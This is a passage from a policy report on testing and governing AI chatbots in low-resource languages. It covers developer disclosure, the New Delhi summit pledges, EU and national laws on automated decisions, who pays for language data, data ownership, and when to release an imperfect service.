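Long conversations are even harder to test. The conversations in *UbuntuGuard* have three to five turns, and those in the pressure test of *Inspect India Evals* have three. But advice can become dangerous because of something a user mentioned weeks before, as with the Indian ChatGPT user who had undergone intestinal surgery. Testers can't write a test for every such case, because even if a user has only three possible replies at each of ten turns, there are 59,049 possible conversations. They can sample some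 of these, but they will also need users who agree to share their real conversations and reviewers who can read them in the original language.

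## What companies, funders and governments are asked to do

Testing a service in every language costs money, and the results help users only if the operator publishes or acts on them. Nicholas and Bhatia recommended that companies, funders and governments each do part of this work. The table lists their main recommendations from 2023 and what had come of them by late 2026.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | By late 2026 |
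|---|---|---|
| Companies | Disclose the languages a system is used and trained in | Some developers publish test scores by language, but few say how much text they train on in each |
| Companies | Keep the system's task narrow | Some health and enrolment services do, while general chatbots answer almost anything |
| Companies | Let people appeal to a reviewer who knows their language | Some laws give a right to a review, but not to a reviewer who knows the language |
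| Companies | Publish human rights impact assessments | EU public bodies must assess high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| Funders | Pay for research communities in each language | About 60 organisations have signed a joint commitment that names no sums |
| Governments | Never let a model alone decide on benefits or immigration status | The EU, Brazil and Kenya have partial limits |
| Governments | Test public chatbots in every language offered | India has published test software, but no error rates for its main language platform |
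| Governments | Do not require automated moderation | Short legal deadlines for removing posts push companies towards it |

### What developers disclose

Nicholas and Bhatia wanted companies to say which languages they use a model in, which ones they trained it on and how much text they had in each. They cited BLOOM, an open multilingual model that the French government helped to fund, as a good example. Its developers documented its 1.6-terabyte training set, which researchers can inspect. OpenAI, by contrast, described some of the training data for GPT-3 but almost none for GPT-4, and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever called the earlier openness "just not wise".

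Leading developers now publish more about results than about data. Someone choosing a model for a Yoruba service can use Anthropic's or OpenAI's scores, which is an improvement on 2023, but those scores cover exam questions, not safety.

Much less is public about safety training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* that such training "rarely occurs in non-English languages", except for a handful with plenty of text. The statement names no company, so a Hausa speaker cannot use it to choose a chatbot. EU law also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. These summaries would help more if they gave the amount of text in each language.

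A bare list of supported languages can do more harm than good. In 2022 Meta announced a translation model for more than 200 languages, and within months Google announced an initiative to cover 1,000. Nicholas and Bhatia objected that neither company had made clear what it meant for a model to "work" in a language. A hospital would learn more from one sentence reporting how many emergencies a particular version of a model missed when it sorted 500 Amharic messages from patients.

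### The pledges made in New Delhi

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of government summits on AI and the first in the Global South. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments there. The developers promised to publish anonymised figures on how people use their systems and to improve their tests in under-represented languages and cultural settings. *The Big Picture* (2026), a summary of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven of the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Sarvam AI. None of the eleven is Chinese, although Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek are an obvious choice for organisations that want a free model to run themselves.

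The usage figures are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. If companies break them down by language, researchers will be able to estimate how many people ask chatbots for health advice in Hausa or Nepali, which they cannot do with today's adoption statistics.

The promise about testing is vaguer. Published accounts of it mention no deadline, list of languages or minimum score, so a company could arguably keep it by adding one more translated test. Ready-made tests are also scarce. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (2026), by Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, cites a Microsoft Research survey which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one public test.

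Checking whether companies keep their promise will be hard. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through schemes such as the Hiroshima framework, in which companies voluntarily describe how they manage AI risks (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*). Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) reviewed the first round of reports and found that the framework's flexibility had encouraged a wide range of organisations to take part but made their reports hard to compare. The OECD was preparing a streamlined version of the framework in March 2026. A version useful for the New Delhi pledge would have every company report errors on the same tasks in the same languages. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, says it will track progress on promises from all four summits.

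Bhatia, who co-wrote the 2023 warning, and her colleagues welcome the pledge but want people outside the companies to do some of the testing. They ask companies to publish detailed results regularly and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who test models in good faith. Some companies already give researchers access, but they choose the researchers. A company testing its own models can also choose languages in which it expects them to do well. Its own tests still have an important advantage, because it can run them before release, when faults are easiest to fix.

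A binding international agreement looks unlikely for now. Nolan (2026) reports in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his summit speech. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that companies had made any commitments.

### Rules for hiring, benefits and asylum

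The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed legal duties. It regulates systems according to the risks they pose (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). Programs that rank job applicants, help decide who gets public benefits or help assess asylum claims generally count as high-risk.

Employers and welfare offices do not have to meet these duties yet. The National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that an amending regulation postponed the rules on hiring to 2 December 2027. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same date for the rules on migration and access to essential services.

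From then on, developers of high-risk systems will have to use data that suit the place and setting where people will use the system, state its accuracy, and design it so that a person can oversee it. Employers and public offices will have to tell applicants that they are using such a system. Public bodies will also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. Nicholas and Bhatia had asked for broader assessments, published at every stage from development onwards, that considered the risks to speakers of each language.

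The Act sets no minimum accuracy for any language, but a developer who sold a program for assessing statements in Tigrinya after testing it only in English would have trouble showing that the test data suited the setting. The duty to show this could help speakers of low-resource languages in Europe, but only if it is enforced.

The EU's AI Act exempts some programs that only prepare material for a decision from most of its high-risk rules. Its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example, on the grounds that such tasks pose very little risk to the decision. But an Afghan woman lost her asylum claim in an American court because "I" was mistranslated as "we" in this kind of document. An asylum office in the EU could make the same mistake with an exempt program.

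The 2026 amendment may make bias easier to find. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. An auditor checking whether a hiring program disadvantages Tigrinya speakers has to know which applicants speak Tigrinya. Without that data, an employer can truthfully report no sign of bias even if the program is biased. But an applicant's language can reveal their ethnic origin, which EU law protects especially strictly.

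Few people in the Global South will benefit directly, because the Act mainly covers systems sold or used in the EU. A job seeker in Chennai or Nairobi has to rely on national law, often a data protection law written for computer systems in general. The table compares some of the main provisions.

| Law | Applies from | What it gives someone affected by a decision | What it requires about language |
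|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation | 2018 | In most cases, human review if a program alone made a decision with serious effects | Plain wording, but no particular language |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | December 2027 | Notice that a high-risk system was used | No minimum accuracy in any language |
| India's data protection act of 2023 | May 2027, on the timetable set in November 2025 | Accurate and complete data behind the decision, but no general right to human review | Requests for consent in English or any of 22 Indian languages |
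| Brazil's data protection law | 2020 | A review if a program alone made the decision, though not necessarily by a person | No particular language |
| Kenya's data protection act of 2019 | 2019 | Written notice, and a new decision that a program does not make alone | No particular language |

India's is the only one of the five laws that lists languages, but the list applies to consent requests, not to how well the program performs. Its 22 languages don't include Tulu or Bhojpuri. The state can also use some personal data for benefits without asking for consent again, so a widow claiming a pension may never receive such a request. The duty to keep accurate data could help her more. If a voice agent records her name wrongly and the office refuses her claim because of it, she has a legal argument, but only if she discovers the mistake. Brazil may eventually go further, since its Senate passed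 a broader AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house.

All the rights to a review in the table apply only when a program made the decision alone. If an official spends ten seconds approving a model's recommendation, the office may be able to argue that a person decided. Nicholas and Bhatia likewise said that governments should never rely "solely" on automated systems for benefits or immigration status. A stricter rule, which none of the five laws includes, would require the official to have read the original application or heard it from someone who understands the language.

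Nicholas and Bhatia advise governments not to force platforms to automate moderation, either directly or through short deadlines. Governments have moved away from this advice. A 2021 EU regulation gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order, although it explicitly does not require automated tools. In February 2026, India cut the time for obeying official removal orders from 36 hours to three. These orders identify particular posts, so a platform can obey them without a classifier. But three hours leaves little time to find a moderator who reads Assamese, and removing the post is the safest choice for the company.

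### Which models to pay for

Funders have to decide what kind of model to support and how much to spend. Stanford HAI compares very large multilingual models, regional models and models built for a single language. A very large model is the cheapest way for a big company to add a language. A regional or single-language model can fit local usage more closely, but its developers have less text to train it on and usually less money.

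The largest commercial models are more accurate than regional ones. Claude Fable 5.2 scored almost as well on an exam in Yoruba as in English, while the three models adapted for African languages that Grimbly tested did no better than guessing. This is partly a comparison of rich developers with poor ones, because nobody has built a regional African model with a budget like Anthropic's. A regional model also helps only its own region. The Indian model Sarvam-M, for example, did poorly in Khmer and Lao.

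Control is a better argument for regional models. Nolan reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, told the New Delhi summit that every government and hospital needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button" of the AI it depends on. A clinic that runs a model on its own computer can keep using it if a foreign company raises its prices or withdraws its service. But the clinic's model will be less accurate, at least for now, so the choice depends on how likely the clinic thinks a withdrawal is and how much harm the extra errors would do.

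Funders can pay for recordings, corrected texts and tests written by local speakers before settling this question, because these are useful for all three kinds of model. Nicholas and Bhatia suggest giving the money to research communities such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and AmericasNLP, which works on Indigenous languages of the Americas. They describe an Italian event called EVALITA as an example to follow. Researchers first submit datasets for new tasks, such as identifying misogyny, and then compete to build the best program for each. The published results attract more researchers, who produce more datasets. Someone has to pay to start this cycle for a language that has no datasets or tests and that few conferences cover.

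### Why companies underpay for language data

Companies may not pay even when the data would be worth more than they cost. As an invented example, suppose that a large collection of Maithili speech costs $2 million, and that each of six companies would earn an extra $500,000 by using it. Together they would gain $3 million. But a company that paid for the whole collection would lose $1.5 million, and if somebody else paid and published the data, it would get its $500,000 for nothing. Each company therefore waits for another to pay. With *n* companies, a gain of *b* for each and a cost of *C*, this free-rider problem arises whenever

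$$b < C < n \times b$$

Governments or charities can end the wait by paying. They can also count benefits that earn companies nothing, such as a pension that reaches a widow because a voice agent understood her. The obvious objection is that taxpayers would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world. In the example, the six companies could solve the problem themselves by paying $333,000 each, and each would still gain more than it paid. The case for public money is stronger for languages whose speakers are so few or so poor that even the companies' combined gain is less than the cost.

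*Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint commitment published by the Gates Foundation in 2026, could become a way to share the cost. About 60 organisations have signed it, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, Masakhane, Bhashini, Senegal's digital ministry and the World Bank. They want an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in today's models to be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice" within five years. They plan to build open collections of language data, track progress with tests, turn the data into working tools and protect people's privacy.

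The target does not say how well the tools must work, so a voice assistant that mishears half of what a Santali speaker says would still count. It also counts people rather than languages, so a coalition short of time could make most of its progress in a few dozen large languages and leave thousands of small ones as they are. In the ranking that Nicholas and Bhatia used, the two lowest levels have 1.6 billion speakers in total. Even if the coalition reached all of them, it would need another 1.8 billion people from better-resourced languages such as Hindi and Bengali to meet the target, though the target and the ranking may count speakers differently. Reporting results separately for the smallest languages would show whether this was happening.

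### Who owns the data

Collecting language data can exploit the people who provide it. People earned less than 12 US cents for each question they wrote for the Indian health test, but that test was a research project. A company that used similar material to win customers could earn vastly more from it than the speakers did.

In an essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues, Charukeshi Bhatt of the think tank Carnegie India calls for speakers who label and check data to have long-term, paid work that is treated as skilled labour. She also warns that the work can expose them to disturbing material, which is hard to avoid when they are labelling abuse to train a filter. Her argument is practical as well as moral, because research in Africa found that digital text drawn from laws and government documents felt alien to native speakers, and only people who use the everyday language can supply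 the wording that such text lacks.

Ownership is harder to settle than pay. Stanford HAI recommends letting communities co-own the resources they help create. The Gates Foundation's coalition promises open licences and respect for "data sovereignty", meaning a community's control over its own data. These aims can conflict, because a standard open licence lets any company use the data, and the community cannot later withdraw permission from those who already have it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, kept control of the speech recordings it had gathered and built its own speech recognition program instead of selling the data to outside companies.

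Restricting access to language data can also shut out small developers. If every community negotiated separately, a university in Kampala might have to sign dozens of contracts before it could train a model, and only large companies could afford the lawyers. One compromise is a licence that is free for local and non-commercial users but requires large companies to pay. Small developers could still use the data and speakers would receive some money, although it would be hard to prove that a company had used the recordings without paying.

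### Whether to hold back an imperfect service

Stricter rules could leave some people with no service in their language. Suppose that a thorough test costs $20,000 per language. That is a tenth of a cent per speaker for a language with 20 million speakers, but a dollar per speaker for one with 20,000. An operator that has to test every language it offers may offer fewer, dropping the smallest first.

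There are other arguments against waiting besides cost. An English speaker can use an imperfect chatbot, read the warning and decide whether to trust it. Refusing that choice to a Hausa speaker, who probably has fewer doctors and lawyers to turn to, treats her as less able to judge and leaves her worse served. The Telugu-speaking cleaners and guards who could not use India's official benefits app had no accurate alternative for a chatbot to displace. In Rwanda, chatbots outscored local clinicians on written questions in Kinyarwanda. Delay also slows improvement, because developers learn from real use. And people do not wait for an approved service. Indians and Nigerians had thousands of health conversations with ChatGPT, and someone denied a carefully limited assistant may turn to a general one with fewer safeguards.

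This argument is persuasive for services that people choose to consult. It is much weaker when an office uses a model to assess claimants, because without the model they would still get a human decision, which may be slow or unfair, rather than no service.

Long delays in benefits offices are the best reason to use a model there anyway. An office could let the model approve clear cases at once and send all the others to an official, so that only officials refuse claims. Suppose 1,000 eligible claimants who write in Hindi and 1,000 who write in Maithili now wait three months. If the model can approve 80 per cent of the Hindi claims but only 40 per cent of the Maithili ones, 200 Hindi speakers and 600 Maithili speakers still have to wait. This is a disparate impact, but officials would have 800 claims to read instead of 2,000, so the wait might fall to five or six weeks, and the Maithili speakers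 would also be better off than before. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the gap between the groups matters more than how long the slower group waits. Hiring more officials who read Maithili would reduce both the gap and the wait.

Operators of services that answer people's questions can start with a small number of callers and have a speaker of the language check each conversation. If 150 calls in a row contain no serious error, a serious-error rate of 2 per cent or more is unlikely. Choosing the first users is difficult. The safest place to begin is a town with a clinic, where a nurse can correct mistakes, but people there need the service least.

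Another option is to offer only some tasks. Suppose that, of all the people who need help, a share *r* get a right answer from the new service and a share *w* get a harmful one. Without the service, the shares are *r*₀ and *w*₀. If one harmful answer does as much damage as *k* right answers do good, releasing the service is better when

$$r - r_0 > k\,(w - w_0)$$

If the service raises the share of right answers from 30 to 70 per cent and the share of harmful ones from 2 to 8 per cent, it is worth releasing as long as *k*, the number of right answers needed to make up for one harmful one, is below about 6.7. A wrong answer about an office's opening hours costs a bus fare, so *k* is probably close to 1. For a question about bleeding in pregnancy, *k* could easily be over 100. With the same accuracy, the service would therefore be worth offering for questions about opening hours but too dangerous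 for questions about bleeding, which an operator could route straight to a nurse.

That requires a nurse, and Nicholas and Bhatia also said that chatbots should never entirely replace human intermediaries. Their advice is little help to an operator where there are no intermediaries. A poor state may only be able to afford a phone line shared between districts, but even a few staff could deal with the most dangerous questions if the chatbot handled the routine ones.

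To settle the argument for a particular service, researchers would have to compare people who are offered it with similar speakers of the same language who rely on whatever help they had before. Comparing the service with its English version shows whether it is equally good for everyone, but a service can be worse in Maithili than in English and still be far better than what Maithili speakers have now.

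The researchers would need to follow everyone who needed help, including those who hung up, until a pension was paid or a sick child was treated. With a third group that had access to both the service and a human adviser, they could measure how much of the remaining harm more staff could prevent. The MATRI trial in India came close to this design, but it compared two automated systems and counted messages, so it could not show whether either was better than none. A staged release is a fair way to run such a trial. If a new service can take only half of the applicants in its first months, the operator can choose them by lottery and compare them with those still waiting.
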